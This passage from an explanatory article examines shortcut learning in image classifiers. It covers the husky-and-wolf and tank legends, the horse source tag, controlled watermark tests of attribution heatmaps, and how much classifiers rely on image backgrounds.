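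The researchers ran the same test with a standard network's confusion of kit foxes and red foxes in ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last of three rounds, for the two comparison groups and the three methods that helped significantly with the wolves:

| What people had seen | Huskies and wolves | Kit foxes and red foxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers alone | 62.9 | 58.8 |
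| Answers with sham heatmaps | 61.4 | 48.5 |
| Answers with Grad-CAM heatmaps | 84.1 | 54.1 |
| Answers with Occlusion heatmaps | 78.1 | 55.1 |
| Answers with SmoothGrad heatmaps | 78.0 | 61.4 |

This is much better evidence that heatmaps can reveal a background shortcut. The sham heatmaps didn't help, so the benefit didn't come merely from having something extra to look at. Colin and colleagues did not test LIME, though Occlusion also works by covering parts of the picture. None of the six methods helped significantly with the foxes. The researchers suggest that a heatmap shows which part of a picture influences a model but not what the model detects there. Knowing the part is enough when the heatmap highlights snow in one picture and grass in another, but not when it highlights an ear in both.

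The fall in trust may not be typical either. In *HIVE* (2021), another test of visual explanations with human subjects, people tended to believe predictions that came with an explanation, even when the predictions were wrong. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations caused the belief. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an explanation makes people sceptical of a bad model.

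### How the planted shortcut became an accident

By 2017 people were telling the wolf story without mentioning that the flaw had been planted. That June, Evgeniy Nikolaychuk wrote in an article on data science that a neural network meant to tell dogs from wolves had learned to look for snow and grass. Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes the article and points out that the original researchers had made their classifier bad on purpose.

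A month later Singh, a co-author of the paper, mentioned the classifier in a talk. *Husky or wolf?* (2017), a news item from the University of California, Irvine (UCI), where Singh taught, says that a student created it in a few hours and that it "seemed to work—at first". A longer report by UCI Applied Innovation adds that the classifier was only recognising snow. Neither report mentions that the fault was deliberate. Singh may have explained this in the talk, but someone who read only the reports would think that the student had been fooled.

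The story has since gained details. Petelin and Cenikj (2025) write in *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection* that early attempts at the task achieved high accuracy, "often surpassing human experts", and that the models then failed in real-world scenarios. They cite *Why Should I Trust You?*, but that paper describes a single model, which nobody tried to use outside the study. It gives no accuracy for the model and doesn't compare it with experts.

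The same paper does contain a shortcut that nobody planted, but in text rather than images. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. It classified 94% of the held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On 1,638 web pages about the same subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. After the researchers removed many such words from the training data and retrained it, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the held-out messages but rose to 69.0% on the web pages.

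*LIME*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, describes a similar classifier and tests the explanation by removing words. The classifier gave one message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and LIME gave two header words weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Removing those words should have lowered the probability to 0.31, and the result was close to that. The newsgroup classifier is therefore a better example of an accidental shortcut than the wolf classifier, although it is less famous, probably because email headers are less memorable.

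### The network that learned the weather

In the usual version of the tank story, the US Army wants a neural network that can find tanks hidden among trees. Researchers train one on photographs with and without tanks, and it classifies even the held-back photographs perfectly. It then fails on new ones. Someone notices that all the tank photographs were taken on a cloudy day and all the others on a sunny day, so the network had only learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

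Branwen spent years looking for the source and collected dozens of versions. They disagree about almost everything:

| Year | What the network had to tell apart | What it had learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | Woods with partly hidden tanks and woods without | Sun with the tanks, cloud without |
| 1998 | Trees with hidden tanks and trees without | Cloud with the tanks, sun without |
| 2002 | Friendly and enemy tanks in the Gulf War | Flattering photographs and blurred spy photographs |
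| 2006 | Real tanks and plywood copies | Whether there were clouds |
| 2011 | Forest with camouflaged tanks and forest without | Two rolls of film developed differently |
| 2012 | Landscapes with tanks and landscapes without | Morning and afternoon shadows |
| 2017 | American and Russian tanks | Sunny and cloudy days |

How the mistake is discovered also varies. In one version the discovery takes a few hours, in another the Pentagon commissions its own photographs, and in a third the network fails during a demonstration to the military. One person told Branwen they had heard a version about pigeons in 1984.

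People who cite a source for the tank story usually cite a recent retelling, which can't be traced any further. The most influential retelling is by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, who told the story in a television series broadcast in 1991. Dreyfus and a co-author called it a "legend" in an article the next year, but in a book from the same year Dreyfus told it in nearly the same words without that qualification. In 2011, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave a firsthand account of a similar failure, in which he discovered that a friend's network had sorted pages of music by the notes in one corner. For the tank story, however, Minsky gave no names or dates and said only that it happened at one of America's "research institutions".

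Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked on a real tank-recognition project at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963, using aerial photographs and a layered network of simple units. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it had worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. Neither this recollection nor the paper that he and Randall published in 1964 mentions a failure.

Their network probably could not have relied on brightness either. They first processed the photographs with a Laplacian filter, which replaces each pixel by a measure of how much it differs from its neighbours. If a whole photograph becomes brighter by the same amount, these differences stay the same. According to an earlier report on the work, the filter removes the absolute brightness scale.

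The best clue to the story's origin is a 2013 email from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Fredkin claimed to be the story's source and remembered a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, where someone presented a "random net" that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin remarked from the audience that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. Fredkin suggested that the network might only have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

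In this account the failure is a suggestion from the audience, and Fredkin mentions no test that confirmed it. Branwen proposes that the speaker was presenting Kanal and Randall's work, that people repeated Fredkin's question until it was taken as fact, and that the secrecy of the army reports prevented anyone from correcting it. It is plausible that repetition turned the question into a fact, since the wolf story changed in much the same way within a few years, even though its source was easy to find. The link to Kanal and Randall is more doubtful. Fredkin remembered a random net and two pictures of the same field, while their network had a planned structure and worked on aerial photographs. Fredkin was also recalling a conversation from half a century earlier.

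The tank story is best classed as unsourced, because no one has produced the photographs, the network or a witness, though no one can prove that such a failure never happened. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, still lists it as Incident 29, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". It files Branwen's page as a report on the incident, even though that page concludes that the incident probably never happened.

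Branwen also argues that modern networks would be unlikely to fail this way. Developers often standardise the brightness of pictures, or vary it at random during training, and they usually start from a network that has already learned to respond to edges and shapes. In 2017 the makers of a heatmap tool, who cited the tank story as a reason for building it, tested a standard network by covering parts of a tank picture. The network's answer changed when they hid the tank's treads but hardly changed when they hid the sky. This result fits Branwen's argument, although it comes from only one picture.

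Branwen's broader claim, that biased datasets are seldom a serious problem in practice, is less convincing. Branwen argues that if they were, people would have plenty of real examples and wouldn't need to repeat a fiction. But shortcuts can go unnoticed for years, as the horse source tag did, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that they are rare.

Branwen's own list of real cases includes one that closely resembles the legend. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich led a project to classify photographs of 54 kinds of insects. The specimens were kept in vials of alcohol and sorted into boxes by kind, and student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, with different patterns on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a heatmap showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich's account gives no measurements, but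 it is first-hand and explains how the cue got into the pictures and how the team found it. He advised photographing specimens in random order, even when researchers don't know what might otherwise go wrong.

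## How can one tell that a model relies on a cue?

A model relies on a cue if changing only that cue in a picture would change the model's answer. It isn't enough that the cue correlates with the label in the dataset, or that the model detects the cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which clinical models often encoded a patient's age or sex, but this did not always make their predictions unfair.

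Four kinds of evidence can support the claim that a model relies on a cue. From weakest to strongest, they are a heatmap, a difference in accuracy between pictures with and without the cue, an intervention test, and the model's predictions on real pictures that show the cue without the object.

### From heatmaps to real pictures

A heatmap can draw attention to a cue that people have overlooked, as it did with the horse tag. It can't prove that the model relies on the cue, because the attribution method behind it may highlight a region for reasons that have little to do with the model. *RoentMod* (2025), which presents a tool for editing chest X-rays, cites studies in which heatmaps stayed nearly identical after researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers.

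Accuracy is better evidence, since it is based on the model's actual answers. But even if a model does much worse on pictures without the cue, the missing cue may not be the reason, because the two groups of pictures usually differ in other ways. For example, the deep network in the horse study seemed to do better on pictures with hurdles, but probably because of the horses' pose in mid-jump rather than the hurdles themselves.

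An intervention test avoids this problem by comparing a picture with an edited copy of itself. If removing the cue changes the answer, the model needed the cue to recognise the object in that picture. If adding the cue to a picture of something else changes the answer, the cue was enough, at least in combination with the rest of that picture. However, erasing a tag leaves a filled-in patch, which may itself affect the answer. Image generators can make smoother edits, but *RoentMod* notes that one earlier method of this kind also invents details. A careful test therefore includes a control, such as a different mark of the same size or a second model tested on the same edited pictures.

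A model can be tested on unedited pictures that show the cue without the object. For the horse classifier, these would be photographs with the archive's tag and no horse. If it labelled many of them as horses, the shortcut would be causing mistakes on pictures that people really take, which a test with a pasted tag can't prove. Researchers have collected such pictures for some shortcuts in ImageNet. This evidence ranks highest because it shows the failure itself, but it identifies the cause less precisely than an intervention test, since a tagged photograph of an empty paddock may also contain a fence. It also can't show whether the model needs the tag to recognise a real horse, so the two tests work best together.

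### The watermark experiment

In February 2026 a group of researchers published a controlled test of heatmaps, with the horse tag as their main example. They made three versions of a dataset of 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark with a logo and text, which made the watermark a useful cue. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it didn't help identify the animal. The third had no watermarks. The researchers trained small convolutional networks on each version, with five random splits of the pictures and five starting points.

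They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The networks trained with the useful watermark scored 0.92 on test pictures with the same imbalance, but only 0.79 when the watermark was no longer informative. Both tests used the same photographs of animals, so only the watermarks can explain the fall. The networks had learned the shortcut, but they had also learned something about the animals, since a rule that looked only for the watermark would have scored 0.80 on the first test and 0.50 on the second.

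The researchers then made heatmaps with five attribution methods: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of LRP. For each heatmap they computed the relative importance of the watermark:

RIW = [(1/|W|) Σ_{p in W} |a_p|] / [(1/D) Σ_p |a_p|]

Here a_p is the importance of pixel p, W is the set of watermark pixels, |W| is their number, and D is the number of pixels in the picture. An RIW of 2 means a watermark pixel received twice the importance of an average pixel.

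On test pictures with the watermark, the RIW was around 2 for all three kinds of network, including those trained without watermarks. On the same pictures without the watermark, it was around 1. The next table shows the percentage of the variation in RIW that each factor explained. The edge detector is a simple filter that marks abrupt changes in brightness and doesn't use the model.

| Factor | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ | Edge detector |
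| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark present in the test picture | 45 | 64 | 63 | 67 | 54 | 39 |
| Watermark useful or useless in training | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The heatmaps therefore showed clearly that a picture had a watermark, but hardly at all whether the network had learned to use it.

To find out what the methods were responding to, the researchers inverted the colour code so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The networks classified as well as before. However, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, which suggests that they largely follow the size of the pixel values. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, as expected if they respond to sharp edges.

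A second experiment used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. The researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures scored 0.97, but their score fell to 0.64 when brightness no longer depended on the label. Four of the five methods gave brightness more importance in bright pictures than in dark ones, regardless of what the network had learned.

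The researchers conclude that heatmaps mainly reflect how much a feature stands out in the test picture. But a heatmap that highlights a watermark useless for classification isn't always mistaken. A translucent watermark brightens the fur underneath, and a network may have to detect the watermark to correct for this. The heatmap would then correctly show that the network uses the watermark, but it wouldn't follow that the network uses it as a shortcut.

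### Why a heatmap can mislead

There is also a mathematical reason for caution. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular attribution methods can do no better than guessing at whether a model responds to a feature. The proof covers methods with two properties. One is completeness, which means that the importances φ_j add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the average output for a baseline, such as a black picture:

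Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)]

The other property is linearity. If the model only adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's importance depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Suppose, for example, that a model's only input is the brightness of a watermark, which is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the picture. Completeness then requires the watermark's importance to equal f(1) − f(0). If the model's output rises from 0 to 1 around a brightness of 0.5 and then stays level, the importance is 1, even though making the watermark slightly fainter changes nothing. The same change would greatly affect a model that outputs 0 at brightnesses of 0 and 1 but has a sharp peak at 0.9, yet the watermark's importance there is 0.

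In the worst case, a person who judges by such heatmaps alone will flag models that respond to the feature no more often than models that don't. The theorem concerns changes that stop short of the baseline. In the example, f(1) − f(0) is exactly the effect of removing the watermark completely, so the importance would measure that effect correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks on three image datasets, and all the methods they tried, including LIME, did about as well as guessing. But they tested single pixels, and a tag covers many.

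Their alternative is to change the feature, run the model again, and repeat. They prove that this works with enough runs, as long as the output can't change arbitrarily fast. For a watermark of ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, without false alarms, more than 90% of the models whose output shifts by over 1% when the pixels change by 5%. An intervention test works the same way but involves only the change that someone suspects will matter, so it needs far fewer runs.

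### Evidence in favour of heatmaps

The horse study suggests more encouragingly that visibility alone doesn't determine a heatmap. When a picture had a tag, the deep network's heatmaps still highlighted the horse and rider rather than the tag, and SpRAy put all the network's horse heatmaps in one group. The comparison isn't perfect, since *Analyzing Classifiers* notes that the network worked on lower-resolution pictures, in which small print stands out less.

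The same paper checked the Fisher vector heatmaps by altering regions of a picture, starting with those the heatmap marked as most relevant. The classifier's score fell faster than when the researchers altered regions in random order. The heatmaps must therefore contain some information about what affects the model, but random order is an easy standard that an edge detector might also have beaten.

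The watermark experiment also discarded the sign of each pixel's importance. In Delzer and Bender's example, the opacity of a watermark on portraits depended on whether the person was smiling. In the LRP heatmaps, a bold watermark counted towards "smiling" and against "not smiling". A user learns more from these signs than from the total importance, but only a comparison with a network that ignored the watermark could show whether the signs distinguish it from a network that relies on the watermark.

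Achara and colleagues compare heatmaps over a whole dataset. Alongside the model under examination, they train a second model on data in which a suspected attribute, such as a person's sex, is balanced across the labels, and a third to predict that attribute. For each model, they divide the pictures into regions, rank the regions by importance, and take each region's median rank over all pictures. They suspect a shortcut if the examined model's ranking resembles the attribute model's more than the balanced model's. A conspicuous mark would attract importance in all three models, so the comparison should cancel out part of its effect. In tests on faces and medical scans, the results tracked how strongly the attribute and the labels were correlated in the training data. Achara and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and the method requires someone to identify a suspected attribute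 beforehand.

Methods that hide or change parts of the input have also done well. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tested one on models with a planted shortcut at four strengths. The importance it gave to the pictures' real content fell along with the models' accuracy on clean pictures, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. A rival method's correlation was 0.71 on one dataset and −0.62 on the other. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studied classifiers that receive both a picture and a text. A planted mark raised the picture's share of the importance from 39.6% to 74.9%, and the method flagged every image shortcut with no false alarms. But the test had at most 15 inputs per group, and its shortcut-free inputs had no mark, so it doesn't show whether the method would wrongly flag a mark that the model ignores.

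### What this means for the horse

The heatmap that exposed the horse tag would not by itself prove that the classifier relied on it. Small print in a corner has sharp edges and strong contrast, so an attribution method might highlight it even if the model ignores it. The removal and insertion tests don't depend on the heatmap, because Lapuschkin and colleagues removed or added the tag and checked the classifier's answers. They used the deep network as a control for the removal test.

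The later reports of deep networks using the tag are more open to doubt, because they rely on heatmaps alone. *How Much Can I Trust You?* says its result confirms the Clever Hans effect, but a conspicuous tag could pass its test even if the network doesn't use it. These reports make it plausible that a deep network can learn the tag, but they don't prove it.

### Can a heatmap reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

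Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They first established by intervention which networks relied on a cue. They took pictures that the network did not assign to the cue's class j, added the cue c, and measured how often the answer changed to j:

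spurious score = P(f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j)

A network counted as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. The researchers then compared heatmaps using an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. An ideal heatmap for a network with the tag shortcut would highlight only the tag. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

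| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag present, network relies on it: similarity to the ideal heatmap | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag present, network ignores it: similarity to the same ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag absent: similarity between the two networks' heatmaps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it, less strongly, when the network didn't. When the cue was a blurred background, the methods did poorly at detecting it, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

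Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one randomly chosen group that the model might use spurious cues. Some people saw heatmaps, some saw the training pictures that had most influenced an answer, and some saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a class depends on a concept the user has specified. The table gives the median ratings:

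| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers alone | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores tended to reject the shortcut model. The paper's conclusion that the methods are ineffective without a warning is slightly too strong, because unwarned people with heatmaps rated the shortcut model a point lower than the sound one. Still, their rating of 3 would not have kept the model out of use.

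Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity index is hard to interpret. In their own test with simple shapes, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the first comparison, while ideal heatmaps scored 1. They proposed training a classifier to tell from an explanation whether a model uses a shortcut. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without, and kept 30 of each for testing. The classifier, when given heatmaps, was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing.

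Heatmaps therefore contain information about shortcuts that people often can't see. This is compatible with the watermark experiment, because two heatmaps can give a region almost the same total importance but differ in their finer pattern. But the classifier had been trained on 70 networks with the same shortcut it had to detect, so the result doesn't show that anyone could find an unknown one.

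A cue is even harder to detect when it is missing from the picture, as with LIME and the husky without snow. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a red patch planted in the training pictures and mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. The researchers found the patch by tracing the answer back to the most influential training picture and then to the pixels that mattered in it. A cue that is present can also escape notice. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that shortcuts may be rare or change position, and that heatmaps don't always reveal a shortcut that a model uses consistently.

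*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends attribution methods for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but considers them insufficient for explaining a model's internal computation.

### When is a case well documented?

A shortcut found in an existing dataset counts as well documented if other people can identify the dataset and the model, someone has counted how often the cue occurs with each label, and changing the cue changes the model's answers. The last condition requires either a controlled intervention test on enough pictures to give a rate, or a good number of real pictures that show the cue without the object. A heatmap or an accuracy gap alone makes a case probable at best.

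The evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relies on the horse tag meets most of this standard, but the intervention tests don't show how often changing the tag changed the classifier's answer. The evidence for Dietterich's insect classifier doesn't meet the standard, because only a heatmap links its answers to the bubbles.

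## How much do classifiers rely on backgrounds?

In the wolf example, researchers deliberately chose photographs with snow in the background. Objects and backgrounds are also correlated in ordinary photographs, because boats are mostly photographed on water and aeroplanes in the sky. Classifiers trained on ordinary photographs use these correlations, to an extent that depends on the model, the object and the background.

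### Boats and water

The Fisher vector classifier that responded to the horse tag also relied on the background to recognise boats. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, its heatmaps were brightest on the water at the bottom of the picture, while the deep network's were brightest on the boat. It still scored 70.88 on boats in the VOC test pictures, not far behind the network's 77.20.

Parts of a boat could even count against the label "boat". Lapuschkin and colleagues show pictures in which the Fisher vector classifier assigned negative relevance to sails and hulls below the horizon because they covered water. A person who blocked the water had the same effect, although people appear in almost a third of the boat pictures. The researchers also gave both models a picture of a shipwreck on land. The outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for "boat" in the network, but the Fisher vector classifier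 found strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane".

In pictures of real aeroplanes, this classifier used the sky in the upper half of the image. A tree in front of the sky lowered the score, and so did parts of the aeroplane itself. But the heatmaps also highlighted the aeroplanes, so the classifier didn't rely only on the sky.

To compare all twenty classes, the researchers defined the outside-inside relevance ratio. VOC's makers had drawn a box around each object, so one can average the relevance outside the boxes and divide it by the average inside:

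μ = [(1/|P_out|) Σ_{q in P_out} R_q] / [(1/|P_in|) Σ_{p in P_in} R_p]

Here R is a pixel's relevance, P_out is the set of pixels with positive relevance outside the boxes for the class in question, and P_in is the corresponding set inside them. If these pixels have an average relevance of 0.02 outside the boxes and 0.04 inside, the ratio is 0.5. A high ratio means much of the model's evidence comes from the surroundings.

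The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the network, and its ratios were particularly high for boats and aeroplanes. They were also high for chairs, dining tables, sofas and potted plants. These objects often appear in the same rooms, so a model can learn to recognise a chair partly by the table next to it. The network also had relatively high ratios for chairs, dining tables and sofas. The Fisher vector classifier used little context for bicycles, cars and motorbikes, probably because a street background doesn't help distinguish them.

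The ratio is a rough measure. The box around a slim aeroplane taking off at an angle contains a lot of sky, which counts as part of the object. An average can also hide a shortcut that affects few pictures. The network's ratio for aeroplanes was among its lowest, even though it responded to the blue padding in a small group of aeroplane pictures.

The boat shortcut is probable but not well documented. The heatmaps are consistent across almost all the boat pictures, and they probably don't just highlight whatever stands out, since a boat usually stands out more than the water around it. But the researchers report no test in which they replaced the water, and the shipwreck is a single picture.

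### Cows on beaches and animals at new cameras

The best-known example of a classifier failing because of the background is a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, submitted three photographs of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. The service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow in a pasture. Its five most confident labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "beach" but no animal. It returned "mammal" for a third picture, also by the sea.

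These three pictures illustrate the problem but don't measure it. The classifier might have ranked "cow" sixth for the beach picture, and "beach" is a correct label for a picture of a beach. Beery and colleagues didn't train a classifier that mistakes cows on sand for camels, though people also cite their paper for one. Bell and Wang, for example, do so by way of a later paper.

Their actual experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take pictures when they detect heat or movement. Each camera photographs the same scene again and again, so a classifier can learn which animals tend to appear in front of which bushes. The researchers chose 20 locations in the American Southwest and trained an ImageNet-trained network further on pictures from ten of them, using only pictures taken on even days. They then tested it on the odd days at the same locations, and on pictures from nine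 other locations. They repeated the experiment with pictures cropped to the animal. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the classifiers got wrong, leaving out pictures without animals:

| | Familiar locations | New locations | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole picture | 19.06 | 41.04 | 21.98 |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14 | 19.56 | 11.42 |

The error rate on whole pictures more than doubled at new locations. The mix of species was similar overall, so it probably doesn't explain the increase. More pictures from the same cameras would not have helped much. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

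The background can't be the only cause, however. Cropping removes most of it, yet the error rate on cropped pictures still more than doubled. Cameras also differ in lighting, type and angle, and a crop contains a little background around the animal. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of British wildlife cameras, attributes the gap found by Beery and colleagues largely to the repeated backgrounds. That is plausible for whole pictures, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the background from that of the other differences between locations.

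*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes new locations as a persistent difficulty and recommends testing at unseen sites rather than on randomly selected pictures. Many current systems use one model to find and crop the animal, then another to name it.

### Swapping the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures

To test how much a classifier relies on the background, researchers can keep the object in a picture and change only what is behind it. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this with ImageNet pictures in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped ImageNet categories into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, each with 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures. They located the objects with ImageNet's boxes and traced their outlines with a program called GrabCut. They used the boxes and outlines to make seven altered versions of the dataset, and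 removed badly cut objects from the test pictures by hand.

The next table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on the original training set and the other on a set about four times as large. Guessing would score 11%.

| Test pictures | Smaller training set | Larger training set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 85.95 | 96.32 |
| Object on a background from the same class | 73.80 | 89.90 |
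| Object on a background from a random class | 53.58 | 75.60 |
| Object on a background from the next class in a fixed order | 48.77 | 71.21 |
| Object on black | 63.23 | 84.12 |
| Background only, object's outline filled with black | 42.22 | 55.78 |
| Background only, object's box filled with black | 32.94 | 34.02 |
| Background only, object's box filled with strips of background | 40.54 | 43.60 |

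Cutting and pasting lowers accuracy somewhat by itself, so the fairest measure of reliance on the background is the difference between the second and third rows. Both rows use pasted objects, but the background always fits the class only in the second. The difference is 20.2 points for the smaller training set and 14.3 for the larger one. For a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, it was only 6.0 points. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain this improvement, since more pictures and finer categories each reduced the difference by a little at most.

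The last three rows show that the background alone is often enough to identify the class. A network trained only on objects against black still classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly, so part of that success comes from the size of the missing object.

The paper's most quoted figure is 87.5%, the share of objects for which the researchers found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. The most effective insect background made a network classify 52% of the objects from other classes as insects. These are worst cases, found by searching many backgrounds for one that causes an error. On random backgrounds, the network with the larger training set was right three times out of four.

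Xiao and colleagues also estimate that the network with the smaller training set needed the background for 35% of the test pictures, meaning that it classified them correctly when they were unaltered but not when the object was on a random background. This figure is probably too high, because cutting and pasting alone would have made some objects unrecognisable. In just 3% of pictures, the original background misled the network about an object it could otherwise recognise, so the background helped far more often than it hurt in pictures from the same source as the training data.

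### Later classifiers

The more accurate models that Xiao and colleagues tested tended to lose less accuracy when the background changed, although they were also better at predicting the class from the background alone. In newer studies, classifiers still rely on backgrounds, but less than before.

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and tested 40 ImageNet classifiers. Half of the classifiers served to find the most harmful combinations. For these 20, the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the objects gained or lost compared with the same objects on plain grey:

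| | Sky | Grass | Sea | Building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aeroplane | −5.5 | −44.1 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| Cat | −6.2 | −23.9 | −23.7 | −13.5 |
| Truck | −0.5 | −18.9 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| Dog | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

Recognising aeroplanes depends on the sky here too, a decade after the Fisher vector study. The sky's plainness doesn't seem to explain this, because snow is also plain and lowered the score by 30 points. Dogs may appear unaffected by the background partly because of the scoring. Li added up the probabilities of all ImageNet categories that belong to a label, and ImageNet has more than a hundred kinds of dog.

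Li then matched each object with a different background, choosing the pairing that did the most harm overall, and tested it on the other half of the classifiers, using new photographs. To rule out damage from the pasting, Li kept only the 14 classifiers whose number of correct answers barely changed when an object was pasted back into its own picture. Their average accuracy was 50.3% with random pairings and 43.7% with the harmful one. Classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy generally lost less accuracy.

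Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, asked whether the harm grows as the background becomes less related to the object. They measured how different two classes i and j are by comparing the lists of weights, u_i and u_j, that a classifier uses to recognise them:

D_ij = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖)

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The researchers combined the distances from ten classifiers. They erased the original object from each of 1,137 backgrounds, pasted objects onto them, and tested 35 models. Every model's accuracy fell steadily as distance increased, dropping 9 to 19 points between the most and least related backgrounds. Six representative models identified the erased object from the background alone 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 categories.

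Nature scenes caused most of the harm, but some human-made surroundings made unrelated objects easier to recognise. The decline was steady when distance was measured by how classifiers separate the classes, but the curve looked different when distance was based on a dictionary-like hierarchy of words.

In some of the errors, the model detected the object despite the background but still gave the wrong answer. Bersch and colleagues studied the internal workings of a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and combines information from them. In one group of wrong answers, many patches still indicated the correct class, which was among the model's top five answers 98.7% of the time.

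A newer design can also depend more on backgrounds than an older one. A diffusion classifier uses an image generator to reconstruct a picture under each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest error. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found such a classifier more sensitive to background changes than a conventional one in every condition tested. With the background removed, the diffusion classifier was right 81.30% of the time, compared with 97.14% for the conventional model. This is probably because the method adds up the error over all pixels, so a large background can outweigh a small object.

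### Is it wrong to use the background?

People use backgrounds too. A blurred shape on a lake is probably a boat, and someone who ignored the lake would be less likely to recognise it. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue that researchers too readily dismiss such links between objects and backgrounds as spurious. They point out that a dog's owners may be the best clue to which dog is in a photograph, and that many fungi grow only in certain surroundings.

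To test the value of context, they compared a standard network's accuracy on whole pictures and on pictures that a detector had automatically cropped to the object:

| Test pictures | Whole picture | Cropped to the object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 82.35 | 82.23 |
| ImageNet-A, chosen because classifiers had failed on them | 10.36 | 29.99 |
| ObjectNet, household objects in unusual places and positions | 25.70 | 39.25 |

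Cropping made almost no difference on ordinary ImageNet pictures but helped a lot on the two harder sets. Cropping also enlarges the object, so removing misleading backgrounds accounts for only part of the benefit. On ObjectNet, cropping to the centre of the picture raised accuracy to 37.53%, nearly as much as finding the object first and cropping to it.

For fungi, cropping lowered accuracy from 47.57% to 44.96%, even though the researchers had retrained the network on cropped pictures. This supports the objection, although the detector was less precise on fungi, so some of the loss may come from bad crops. But cropping and retraining raised accuracy from 37.91% to 94.31% on computer-generated pictures in which each dog breed had its own background in training and a different one in the test.

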